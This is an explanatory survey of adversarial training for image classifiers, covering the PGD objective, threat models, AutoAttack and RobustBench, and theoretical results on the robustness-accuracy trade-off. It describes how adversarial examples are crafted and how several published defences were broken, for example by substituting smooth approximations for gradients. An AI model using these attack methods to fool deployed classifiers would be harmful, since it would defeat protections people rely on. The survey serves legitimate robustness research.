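# Adversarial training: what it costs in accuracy and how well its assumed attacker matches real ones

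## The standard method and the attacker it assumes

Adversarial training is a method for making machine-learning models harder to fool. During training, a program alters the inputs so that the current model gets them wrong, then trains the model on the altered inputs with their correct labels. Most of the research is on image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist++*, still call it the most effective defence against such alterations, but add that it tends to lower accuracy on unaltered pictures.

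An *adversarial example* is an input altered on purpose so that a model gets it wrong. The usual illustration, repeated in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), is a photograph that a network correctly labels as a panda, next to one that looks identical to a human but gets a different label. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change to a picture that would make a network assign it to a wrong class of their choosing, and found one for every picture on every network they tried. Random noise does far less damage. On handwritten digits, noise so heavy that a person could hardly read them still left about half correctly classified, while crafted changes roughly a sixteenth as strong left none. They also found that a fair share of the pictures made to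 fool one network fooled others, even networks trained on different data.

*Clean accuracy* is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. *Robust accuracy* is the share of test inputs that it still classifies correctly under a specified attack.

### How small changes add up

A linear model shows the mechanism most plainly. Such a model multiplies each input value by a weight, adds up the products, and decides by whether the total (the score) is above or below zero. Suppose an attacker may change every input value by at most epsilon. The best strategy is to lower each value that has a positive weight by epsilon and to raise each value that has a negative weight by the same amount. Every one of these changes pushes the score down, so the total drop is epsilon times the sum of the absolute weights:

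$$\text{largest drop in score} = \epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$$

A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 input values (three colours per pixel), each on a scale from 0 to 1. If every weight has size 0.01 and epsilon is 8/255, about 3% of the scale, the attack lowers the score by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96. A picture with a score of 0.9 changes class, though no colour value has moved far enough for most people to notice. If each value instead moved up or down by epsilon at random, the changes would mostly cancel, and the score would typically shift by about 0.017. Choosing the signs makes the attacker's shift about 55 times larger (the square root of 3,072).

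In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed a general explanation for why models with many inputs are vulnerable: small changes to each input add up to a large change in the output. They tested this on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Moving each pixel by up to a quarter of its range in the worst direction raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. For deep networks, they approximated the worst direction using the gradient, which shows whether raising or lowering each input value increases the model's error. Their *fast gradient sign method* takes one step of size epsilon along the sign of the gradient.

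The step works on deep networks, but the explanation fits them less well. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) computes exactly how networks behave along the path between an image and its adversarial version, and reports that they are less linear there than along a path in a random direction. The arithmetic above is therefore exact for linear models but only an intuition for other models.

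### The objective

The formulation that most later work uses comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\underset{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}{\mathbb{E}}\;\Bigl[\,\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\; L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Bigr]$$

Here x is an input, such as a picture, and y is its correct label. The pair comes from 𝒟, the distribution of data the model is meant to work on, and 𝔼 is the average over that distribution. θ is all the model's parameters. L is the loss, a number that is large when the model gives the correct label a low probability. δ is the change the attacker adds to the input, and 𝒮 is the set of changes the attacker may make. The *perturbation set* is all the inputs x + δ that the assumed attacker may submit.

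The inner maximum is the highest loss that any permitted change δ can cause on a given training input. The outer minimum is taken over the model's parameters, to make the average of these worst-case losses as low as possible. Fixing δ at zero gives ordinary training.

For a linear model, the inner maximum has the exact solution computed above. Adversarial training is then ordinary training with each example's margin, the distance by which its score falls on the correct side of zero, reduced by epsilon times the sum of the absolute weights. No such formula is known for deep networks, so training has to search separately for a δ that produces a high loss on each picture.

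### Projected gradient descent and its price

The search method is *projected gradient descent*, or PGD. Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They used colour values from 0 to 255 and an epsilon of 8. The procedure for each picture is as follows.

1. Start at a random point in the perturbation set, with every colour value within 8 of its original.
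2. Run the model on this picture and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each colour value.
3. Move every colour value by 2 in whichever direction raises the loss.
4. Pull any value that now lies more than 8 from its original back to the limit. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been seven moves, then update the model's parameters once, using the final picture and the correct label.

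In symbols, one move is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)$$

where α is the step size (2 in this case) and Π is the projection.

Most of the computation is in step 2. Computing a gradient takes one pass forward through the network and one pass back, about as much work as an entire update in ordinary training, so seven moves and one update take about eight times the work. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, used each backward pass both to alter the picture and to update the parameters, and reported training 7 to 30 times faster than other strong methods. Even so, according to *Fast is better than free* (2020), their method needed over ten hours for CIFAR-10 and two days for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, while ordinary training took minutes and hours respectively.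 *Improving the affordability of robustness training for DNNs* (2020) reports that adversarial examples from the early phase of training have little influence on the final model, so a trainer can use unaltered pictures at first and begin the search later.

Cutting the search to a single fast gradient sign step reduces the computation needed for training. When Mądry and colleagues tried this with a large epsilon, the network learned to handle the narrow range of images that one step produces but had no resistance to PGD.

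The inner problem has many local maxima, and seven steps of PGD could easily stop at a poor one. Mądry and colleagues tested this by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures. The runs ended in different places with nearly the same loss, and no run did much better than the others. From this they conjectured that a model that withstands PGD would withstand any attack that relies on gradients. The parameter update also lacks a full theoretical justification, because it treats the worst-case picture as fixed although a changed model would have a different worst case. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, justifies this for smooth functions and exact maxima. Neural networks of the usual kind are not smooth and PGD finds only approximate maxima, so the support comes from experiments, in which the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training.

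### The attacker inside the formula

A *threat model* is a statement of the attacker's goal, knowledge, abilities and resources. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats it as part of the defence, because without it nobody could say what would count as breaking the defence. The paper lists goals, knowledge and capabilities, much as *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017) had done for older kinds of classifier. *SoK* (2024), a survey of what attackers know, adds resources, meaning the data and computing power available to them. The standard objective makes an assumption about each of the four, though the formula leaves most of these assumptions implicit.

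The assumed attacker wants any misclassification. The inner maximization raises the loss on the correct label, regardless of which wrong label replaces it. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) calls this an untargeted attack, whereas a targeted attacker wants one particular wrong label. The training objective also defends every class equally. Carlini and colleagues give malware detection as a case where this is unnecessary, because a defender worries about malicious programs that pass as harmless but may not care about the reverse.

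Step 2 of PGD uses the gradient of the loss, which can't be computed without the model's parameters. The attacker in the formula knows all of them throughout training. *Wild Patterns* (2017) describes weaker attackers by how much they know about the training data, the features the model uses, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters.

The assumed attacker can set each input value directly and independently, with more precision than a printed sign or a camera would preserve, but he cannot change any value by more than epsilon. He acts only after training and cannot tamper with the training data or the model. The formula does not require the altered input to correspond to an object that could exist, or to still serve the attacker's purpose.

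The standard method takes the maximum over the whole perturbation set without accounting for the computing time or repeated attempts an attacker might need to search it. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) defend leaving out computing time, arguing that a model that takes ten seconds to fool is no more robust, in any sense that matters, than one that takes one second.

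The shape of the perturbation set is also a choice, and two shapes are most common. The *l-infinity* set allows every colour value to change by up to epsilon. The *l2* set limits the length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. For CIFAR-10, with colour values from 0 to 1, the usual limits are 8/255 for l-infinity and 0.5 for l2. At these limits, neither set contains the other. An l2 attacker may change one colour value by 0.5, which the l-infinity limit forbids. An l-infinity attacker may change all 3,072 values by 8/255, which gives a change of length 1.74, more than three times the l2 limit. In the linear example, the l2 attacker can lower the score by at most 0.28, compared with 0.96 for the l-infinity attacker.

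Both shapes are useful because a small enough change of either kind should leave the correct label unchanged, so a model that changes its answer is plainly wrong. They are also easy to compute with. Mądry and colleagues called fuller notions of visual similarity an important direction for future research, and Carlini and colleagues concede that an attacker limited to a fixed amount of change per input is a poor match for real threats.

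### Why the attacker knows everything

A *white-box* attacker knows the model's parameters and any defence it uses. A *black-box* attacker does not know the parameters and can at most submit inputs and see outputs. A black-box attacker can still attempt a *transfer attack* by computing adversarial examples on their own model and using them on the target. An *adaptive* attack is designed with knowledge of the defence, whatever else the attacker knows.

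Part of the case for testing with white-box attackers comes from cryptography. Kerckhoffs' principle, from 1883, holds that a system should stay secure even if its design becomes public. Carlini and colleagues apply it to machine learning and allow a defender to keep a secret only if it is easy to replace and impossible to work out by querying the system, as with an encryption key. Researchers sometimes rely on the principle too heavily. On its own, it doesn't justify giving the attacker a model's trained parameters, because it applies to the method of defence and the parameters are not part of that method. Athalye and colleagues require only that the attacker in a credible threat model know the architecture and training algorithm and be able to submit queries.

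The attacker is also given the model's parameters because this makes the measurement of robustness more accurate. A white-box attacker can do anything a black-box attacker can, so a model that is robust against white-box attacks is also robust against black-box ones. According to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), white-box testing became the most common kind because the strongest attacks yield the most accurate measurement. Results for the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues show how much weaker attacks can overstate robustness. The model classified 45.8% of the test pictures correctly against PGD computed on the model itself, 64.2% when the attack came from a separately trained copy, and 86% when it came from a copy without adversarial training. The last figure is so close to the model's 87.3% accuracy on unaltered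 pictures that this test alone would have revealed almost no weakness.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the ICLR 2018 conference, all of which claimed robustness against white-box attackers. Seven relied on what they named obfuscated gradients. These defences left the adversarial examples in place but disrupted the gradient that an attacker would follow to find them. Some inserted operations with no useful gradient, some added randomness, and some ran the input through so many stages that the gradient vanished or exploded. Athalye and colleagues found a way around each of these methods. Where an operation had no useful gradient, they ran the model as usual on the forward pass and substituted a smooth approximation of the operation on the backward pass. Where the defence was random, they averaged the gradient over many draws. They broke six of the seven defences completely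 and the other partially.

One of the six, thermometer encoding, replaced each colour value with a row of ones and zeros. When it was combined with adversarial training, its reported accuracy under attack was 80% at an epsilon of about 8/255. The new attack reduced that to 30%, lower than adversarial training achieves by itself. In the defence's own tests, transfer attacks had already done more damage than white-box ones, which should be impossible if the white-box attack is working properly.

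The two defences whose claims survived were the method of Mądry and colleagues and a variant of it with much more modest claims. Both are forms of adversarial training, which is a large part of why adversarial training became the standard. This evidence is imperfect, since whether a defence is broken depends on who tries and how hard, but attempts have continued for years. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke thirteen more defences, all of which had already been through adaptive tests by their own designers. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reviews this record and still counts adversarial training among the few defences that hold up, but notes that the method scales poorly to large models and protects badly against attackers outside the threat model.

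### AutoAttack and RobustBench

The true robust accuracy of a network usually cannot be computed. Computing it would require checking every point in the perturbation set around every test image, and even for networks with a single layer this problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves it efficiently in general. Published robust accuracy is instead measured by running an attack. This gives an upper bound, because every image on which the attack succeeds is vulnerable, but an image on which it fails may still be vulnerable to a stronger attack. Careless testing misses more of these vulnerable images and so overstates robust accuracy.

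*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) identifies two weaknesses in PGD. First, its step size is fixed, and a poor choice leaves the search stuck. Second, when a model is extremely confident, the gradient of the usual loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and the attack has no direction to move in. Dividing such a model's scores by a constant can make the attack work again without changing any of the model's decisions.

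AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that reduce their step size when progress stalls, one using the usual loss and the other a loss that ignores the scale of the model's scores. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the model's label. The fourth, the Square Attack, is a black-box attack that tries random changes and checks the model's scores, up to 5,000 times per picture. Because it uses no gradients, it helps guard against obfuscated gradients. A picture counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the designers had reported for 48 of 49 published models, and the gap was more than ten percentage points for 13 of them. The gap was three points for the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues, which supports their conjecture about PGD fairly well.

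RobustBench, a public leaderboard described in *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), tests submitted models with AutoAttack. It fixes the limit on changes to an image at 8/255 or 0.5 for the small pictures of CIFAR-10, depending on the shape of the set of allowed changes, and at 4/255 for ImageNet. Its maintainers run the test themselves. They exclude models with zero gradients, models with random components and models that solve an optimisation problem for each input, because standard attacks tend to fail on these whether or not they are robust. Anyone may submit a stronger attack, and the leaderboard then also shows the lower accuracy. This rule and the exclusions are concessions to Tramèr and colleagues, who argue that no automatic procedure can replace an attack built for the specific defence.

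Models on RobustBench's l-infinity and l2 lists are tested against the same kind of perturbation set they were trained on, so a high rank shows robustness only to that attacker. *VanillaBench* (2026), which calls RobustBench the most widely used benchmark of its kind, points out that it lists no ordinarily trained models, so readers cannot tell how much clean accuracy was lost in making a model robust.

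## Mathematical results: when robustness must cost accuracy

The loss of clean accuracy under adversarial training could come from the task itself, in which case no training method can avoid it. It could also come from too little data, too simple a model, or the training method. Researchers have proved results for each of these causes, but only for invented tasks or idealised data, so how well the results apply to real classifiers depends on how closely real data match the assumptions.

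### A task in which no classifier can have both

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a task with two equally common classes, labelled +1 and −1. Each input has one strong feature and d weak ones:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad\quad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\, 1)$$

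The strong feature equals the label y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each weak feature is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and a mean of η in class +1 and −η in class −1. With p = 0.95, η = 0.03 and d = 10,000 weak features, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label about 51% of the time.

The average of all 10,000 weak features is far more informative than any one of them. Its mean in class +1 is still 0.03, but its standard deviation is only 0.01 (1 divided by the square root of 10,000). The mean is therefore three standard deviations from zero, and the sign of the average matches the label 99.87% of the time. A classifier that uses only this average is more accurate than one that uses only the strong feature, which is right 95% of the time.

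Now suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to 0.06, twice η. Subtracting 0.06 from each weak feature of an input in class +1 moves the mean from 0.03 to −0.03, the same as for class −1. The averaging classifier is then right 0.13% of the time. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 cannot flip its sign, and a classifier that uses only that feature scores 95% with or without the attack.

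Tsipras and colleagues proved that every classifier faces this choice. If its clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ and epsilon is at least 2η, its robust accuracy is at most δp/(1 − p). The proof is short. Let a be the classifier's error rate on unaltered inputs whose strong feature agrees with the label, and b its error rate on those whose strong feature disagrees. The overall clean error is pa + (1 − p)b, which is at most δ. Suppose the attacker reverses the weak features of an input with label +1 and strong feature +1. The result has the same distribution as an unaltered input with label −1 whose strong feature disagrees with its label. The classifier gets the altered input right only when it would have got that unaltered input wrong, which happens with probability b (averaging over the two labels). By the same reasoning, it gets altered inputs right with probability a when the strong feature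 disagrees. Against this attack its accuracy is pb + (1 − p)a, and

$$pb + (1-p)a \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\bigl(pa + (1-p)b\bigr) \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

where the first step uses the fact that p is at least one half.

With p = 0.95, the factor p/(1 − p) is 19, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy. The limit rises to 38% at 98% clean accuracy and to 76% at 96%. At 95% clean accuracy the limit is also 95%, which a classifier using only the strong feature reaches. Robustness in this task therefore lowers clean accuracy by about five points, and neither more data nor a more complex model would reduce that loss.

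The trade-off depends heavily on the size of the attack. The theorem applies to attackers who can reverse the weak features completely. If η were 0.06 and epsilon were 0.03, the attacker could only lower the average of the weak features from 0.06 to 0.03. The averaging classifier would then keep a robust accuracy of 99.87%, and the trade-off would practically disappear.

Tsipras and colleagues also proved that when η is at least 4/√d, a support vector machine (a standard linear classifier) trained on this task has more than 99% clean accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy. Under the same condition, adversarial training gives the weak features no weight, and the resulting classifier has accuracy p on both measures.

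To see whether real data behave similarly, they trained linear classifiers to tell 5s from 7s in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The ordinary classifier gave weight even to pixels that barely correlate with the label, while the adversarially trained one used only pixels whose correlation exceeded a threshold set by epsilon. Ordinary training on just the most strongly correlated pixels produced a more robust classifier than adversarial training did, and adding weaker pixels then raised clean accuracy but reduced robustness. The pattern in the weights is better evidence than the published accuracies. The adversarially trained classifier is reported to score 70.05% on unaltered test digits and 74.65% under attack, which cannot both be right because an attacker can leave a digit unchanged.

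### Natural error, boundary error and TRADES

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split a classifier's errors under attack into two parts:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}}(f) = \mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}(f) + \mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}(f)$$

For every two-class classifier, robust error (100% minus robust accuracy) equals natural error (100% minus clean accuracy) plus boundary error. Boundary error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but that lie within epsilon of a point where its answer changes. This equation does not by itself imply a trade-off, because it allows natural error and boundary error to both be zero.

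Zhang and colleagues give an example in which natural error and boundary error cannot both be zero. They divide the line from 0 to 1 into stripes of width epsilon that alternate between the negative and the positive class, with inputs spread evenly along the line. A classifier that follows the stripes has no natural error, but every input is within epsilon of a neighbouring stripe, so the classifier's boundary error and robust error are both 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" has a natural error of 50% and no boundary error, so its robust error is 50%, the lowest possible. The attacker in this example succeeds by moving the input to a place where the other answer is correct. It is doubtful whether a classifier should resist such a change, and the same doubt applies to images altered so much that their true label changes.

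The split suggests a training objective that penalises each kind of error separately. Counts of errors jump from one whole number to the next, so gradient-based training cannot minimise them directly. Zhang and colleagues replaced both counts with losses that training can minimise, and proved that the result is an upper bound on the robust error beyond the lowest achievable natural error. They also proved that no tighter bound of this kind holds for all data distributions. The resulting method is called TRADES:

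$$\min_f\; \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\, L(f(X), Y) \;+\; \tfrac{1}{\lambda}\max_{X'} L(f(X), f(X'))\Bigr]$$

X is an unaltered input, Y its label, and X′ any altered version within epsilon of X. The first term is lower when the model classifies unaltered inputs correctly. The second is large when some altered version gets a different output from the original, so reducing it pushes the boundary between classes away from the data. Unlike the standard objective, the second term compares the output on the altered input with the output on the unaltered one and doesn't use the label, so a trainer can also compute it on unlabelled data.

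The search for X′ uses PGD but has to start from a slightly noisy copy of X, because at X itself the two outputs are identical and the gradient is zero. The theorem covers only two classes and an exact maximum, so it motivates the version for deep networks and many classes but does not guarantee its results.

The trainer chooses how much clean accuracy to give up by setting λ. In the striped example, a very large λ leads to the classifier that follows the stripes, and a very small one leads to the classifier that always answers "positive". The loss of clean accuracy appears to depend on the task. On CIFAR-10, when Zhang and colleagues raised 1/λ from 0.1 to 5, robust accuracy under PGD rose from 27% to 51% while clean accuracy fell from 91% to 82%. On MNIST, with an epsilon of 0.1, the same change raised robust accuracy from 91% to 96% and lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point.

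The accuracy loss also depends on the training objective. With 1/λ set to 1 and the network design that Mądry and colleagues used, TRADES reached 88.6% clean accuracy and 49.1% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Their own model reached 87.3% clean accuracy and 47.0% robust accuracy under a similar PGD attack. TRADES improved both measures, so at least some of the accuracy lost under the standard objective was avoidable.

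### Predictive but fragile features in real images

The weak features in the Tsipras task are invented, but Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) looked for similar features in real images in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They altered training images so that a network would assign each one to a wrong class, labeled each image with that class, and trained a new network on the result. The labels look wrong to a person because the changes are barely visible. Yet the new network learned to classify unaltered images correctly, according to the summary in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025). Learning from the visible content would have taught the network the wrong answers, so it must have learned from the small alterations, and what it learned must also hold for ordinary images.

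The Tsipras task behaves the same way. If we shift the weak features of every input by 2η towards the wrong class and relabel the input with that class, the weak features agree with the new labels just as they agreed with the old ones, while the strong feature disagrees with the new label 95% of the time. With the numbers above, the best possible classifier for the relabelled data gives the strong feature a weight of the wrong sign but relies mainly on the weak ones, so it still classifies about 99.4% of unaltered inputs correctly.

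*Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ding and Wang, 2026) says that Ilyas and colleagues attribute the trade-off to features that help classify clean images but are sensitive to small changes. The relabelling experiment supports the claim that such features exist and that networks learn them. It does not test whether an image's robust features carry too little information to match the accuracy of all its features together, which a forced trade-off also requires. In the Tsipras task, that condition holds by construction because the strong feature is wrong 5% of the time.

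### Too little data, or too simple a model

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied a setting in which a classifier needs many examples to be both accurate and robust, and the trade-off between the two disappears with unlimited data. As Tsipras and colleagues describe the result, robust accuracy requires more samples than clean accuracy, by a factor that grows polynomially with the number of input values.

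A calculation for a simple task shows how this can happen. Suppose each input has 10,000 features, and each feature averages 1 in one class and −1 in the other, with noise of standard deviation 5. The learner does not know which class has the higher average for each feature. It estimates a weight for each feature by multiplying the feature by the label and averaging over the training samples.

With a single training sample, the typical error in each weight is 5, although the true weight has size 1. These errors mostly cancel on a new input, so clean accuracy is above 99.9%. But an attacker can make them add up, because in any linear model he can lower the score by epsilon times the sum of the absolute weights. With an epsilon of 0.5, this is about 20,000, while a typical score is 10,000, so robust accuracy is close to zero. With 25 samples, the typical error shrinks to about 1, and the attacker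 can lower the score by only about 5,800. The classifier then labels nearly every attacked input correctly, with no loss of clean accuracy.

Tsipras and colleagues found that the effect of adversarial training on clean accuracy depended on the amount of training data. On small subsets of MNIST, it raised clean accuracy, apparently because the altered digits served as extra examples. The benefit shrank as they added data, and on the full training set clean accuracy was lower than with ordinary training. One would expect this result if the task itself forces the trade-off, but a shortage of data could still be the cause, because a dataset large enough for clean accuracy may be far too small for robust accuracy.

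Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, traced the loss of accuracy to fitting altered inputs with a limited number of samples. This can do harm even when the labels are correct, as a small regression example shows. The correct output is the sum of the first two of three features, and the third is irrelevant. The only training input is (1, 0, 0), whose correct output is 1. Many sets of weights fit it, and the smallest (the one with the lowest sum of squares) is (1, 0, 0). If training also includes an altered version of the input, (0.9, 0.1, 0.1), whose correct output is still 1, the smallest weights that fit both are (1, 0.5, 0.5), which give weight to the irrelevant third feature.

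The second weight has moved towards its true value of 1, but the third has moved away from its true value of 0. Whether predictions improve depends on how much each feature varies in ordinary inputs. If the features are uncorrelated with mean zero and the third has four times the variance of the second, learning the correct output for this one altered input raises the average squared error on ordinary inputs by a quarter.

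Raghunathan and colleagues combined adversarial training with robust self-training, which uses unlabelled inputs to limit this damage. An ordinarily trained model labels the unlabelled inputs. The final model is then trained to match the true labels on the training inputs and the first model's labels on the unlabelled ones. In the version built on TRADES, its output on an altered unlabelled input must also stay close to the first model's output on the original. In the regression example, unlabelled inputs would show that the third feature varies widely, and the first model gives that feature no weight. Among the weights that fit both labelled points, (1, 0.8, 0.2) give the predictions closest to the first model's on the unlabelled inputs. They reduce the error to a fifth of what it was before the altered input was added. The final model is better on ordinary inputs as well as on altered ones.

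A model can also be too simple to be robust. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds with Simplicity*, proved a trade-off for linear classifiers on a particular task. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, give the result as

$$(\text{robust error}) + (\text{clean error})^{\gamma} \ge 1$$

for some positive number γ. If γ were one half, a linear classifier with a clean error of 1% would have a robust error of at least 90%. Nakkiran's explanation was that linear classifiers are not complex enough to be both robust and accurate.

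In a variation on the Tsipras task, a linear classifier faces a steep trade-off that the task itself does not impose. Two features, each +1 or −1, replace the strong feature, and the label is their product. A classifier that multiplies the two is always right, and small changes to the input cannot fool it. A linear classifier that sees only these two features can get at most three of the four combinations right. To reach 99% clean accuracy, a linear classifier has to rely on the weak features, and an attacker who reverses those will defeat it on most inputs.

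### How far apart the classes lie

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, tried to settle whether robustness must reduce accuracy on real images by measuring how far apart the classes are. They looked for the two closest images from different classes, measuring distance as the largest difference in any one colour value. If every pair of classes is more than twice epsilon apart, no image can be within epsilon of two classes.

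| Data | Usual epsilon | Smallest distance between training images of different classes | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet (a subset of classes) | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

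All of the distances exceed twice epsilon, except for a few cases that Yang and colleagues had to set aside. In SVHN, these were three of 73,257 images, including a duplicate with conflicting labels.

Yang and colleagues then proved that classes at least 2r apart allow a classifier that is perfectly accurate and robust to any change of up to r. It assigns each input to the class that contains the closest point. Because every other class is at least 2r away, an input changed by less than r is still closer to its own class than to any other, so the answer stays the same. The classifier's scores also change gradually, by at most 1 over a distance of r. They concluded that the trade-off results from current training methods. In their experiments, robustly trained networks did much better on training images than on test images. Adding dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during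 training so that it relies less on any one part, narrowed the gap for two of the methods.

The measurements are weaker evidence than they look, because the theorem requires classes to be far apart in the whole distribution, meaning all the images that could ever come up, and the table covers only the images in the collections. In a space with thousands of dimensions, samples can be far apart even when the distributions they come from overlap completely. In the Tsipras task with 10,000 weak features, for example, two random inputs from opposite classes almost always differ by more than 4 in at least one feature, more than sixty times the epsilon of 0.06. A sample of 50,000 inputs from that task would easily pass the test in the table. A classifier that had memorised the sample could be accurate and robust on every point in it, but the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues shows that no classifier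 can be both on new inputs.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not guarantee perfect accuracy and robustness over the whole distribution. They argue that nearly identical images from different classes must at least be rare, since the test sets contained none. That is a fair inference, but the trade-off in the Tsipras task does not depend on such pairs, because the attacker can make an input statistically indistinguishable from the other class even if the sample contains no similar input.

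This possibility separates the two groups of results. In the Tsipras task and the striped example, a change within epsilon can make an input from one class look like an ordinary input from the other, so some information about the label is permanently lost. The accounts based on scarce data, simple models and imperfect training assume that a classifier both accurate and robust exists, and attribute the loss of accuracy to the difficulty of finding it.

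Nobody knows the full distribution of natural images, so nobody can check directly which assumption holds. Human vision offers indirect evidence. People recognise the objects in most photographs, and a change of 8/255 per colour value rarely alters their answer. A classifier about as accurate and robust as a person is therefore possible. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people are less accurate than the best models on some benchmarks, perhaps because the models use fragile features that people ignore. If so, a model might have to give up its accuracy advantage over people to become robust, but any further loss would be avoidable. The argument from human vision covers only changes that do not mislead people, and it does not apply to data such as network traffic, which people do not classify by eye.

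### How far the boundary moves

Morris and colleagues compared the Bayes classifier, which always picks the more probable class and is the best classifier for unaltered inputs, with the best classifier under attack. Each divides the space of possible inputs into two regions, one for each class. For one class, they measured the farthest that either classifier's region extends beyond the other's. They call it *geometric accuracy* when this distance is small.

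They proved that this distance is at most a constant times epsilon when the Bayes classifier's boundary is smooth, and at most a constant times the square root of epsilon when it has corners. The result assumes that classifiers can take any shape, that the probabilities of the two classes vary continuously, and that near the boundary the gap between these probabilities grows at least in proportion to the distance from the boundary. The proof is by contradiction. If the robust classifier's region extended too far beyond that of the Bayes classifier, cutting a ball out of the excess would lower its robust error, so it could not have been the best classifier.

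Robust training loses more accuracy at corners because it tends to round them off. Rounding a corner to a radius of r shortens the boundary, which lowers the robust error by an amount proportional to epsilon times r. In two dimensions, it also misclassifies a small area near the tip, which adds error proportional to r cubed. The two effects balance when r is proportional to the square root of epsilon.

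The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues covers all classifiers, although the introduction to the paper by Morris and colleagues describes it as a result about linear classifiers. The two results are compatible because Morris and colleagues fix the data distribution and let epsilon shrink, and the Tsipras task also loses its trade-off when epsilon becomes small compared with η.

A small shift in a classifier's boundary can greatly reduce its accuracy when inputs have many dimensions. In the Tsipras task, one classifier might answer +1 when the average of the weak features is above 0, and another only when the average is above 0.06. An attacker can move an input from one boundary to the other by changing each weak feature by 0.06, but the classifiers disagree on about half of all inputs, because nearly every input in class +1 has an average between 0 and 0.06.

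In an earlier result by two of the three researchers, the distance shrank as epsilon to the power 1/(d + 2), where d is the number of input values. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so the distance would hardly shrink as epsilon did. The new exponents are a large improvement because they do not depend on d, but in the smooth case the constant typically grows in proportion to d.

Morris and colleagues also proved a version for finite data, which requires at least about (1/epsilon)^(1.5d) samples. For CIFAR-10 at epsilon = 8/255, that number has more than 6,900 digits. The theorem shows that, under its assumptions, robustness and accuracy become compatible as epsilon goes to zero, but it gives no usable estimate of the loss in accuracy at the epsilons researchers use for images.

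### Superposition

Gorton and Lewis trace both adversarial examples and the accuracy lost by removing them to the way networks store information. A layer with 20 neurons can represent many more than 20 features if most features are absent from most inputs. It does this by giving the features directions that overlap slightly, which is called superposition. The drawback is interference, meaning that when one feature is active, every feature that overlaps with it appears slightly active as well.

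On ordinary inputs the interference is usually small enough for the network to suppress, but an attacker can make it add up. Suppose a feature overlaps with 50 others by 0.1 each, and each of the 50 is active at a strength of 0.1. If the signs are random, the contributions mostly cancel and the feature appears active at about 0.07. If an attacker gives all the contributions the same sign, they total 0.5. These false activations then feed into the next layer, where the same thing can happen again.

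Gorton and Lewis tested whether superposition makes networks vulnerable to attack, using small networks that compress 100 features into 20 neurons and then try to reconstruct them. Making the features rarer increased superposition, and vulnerability rose with it, except for a dip when the networks arranged features in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced the number of features the networks represented. These results are evidence that superposition affects robustness and that training for robustness affects superposition, although some of the adversarially trained networks were more robust than their level of superposition would predict.

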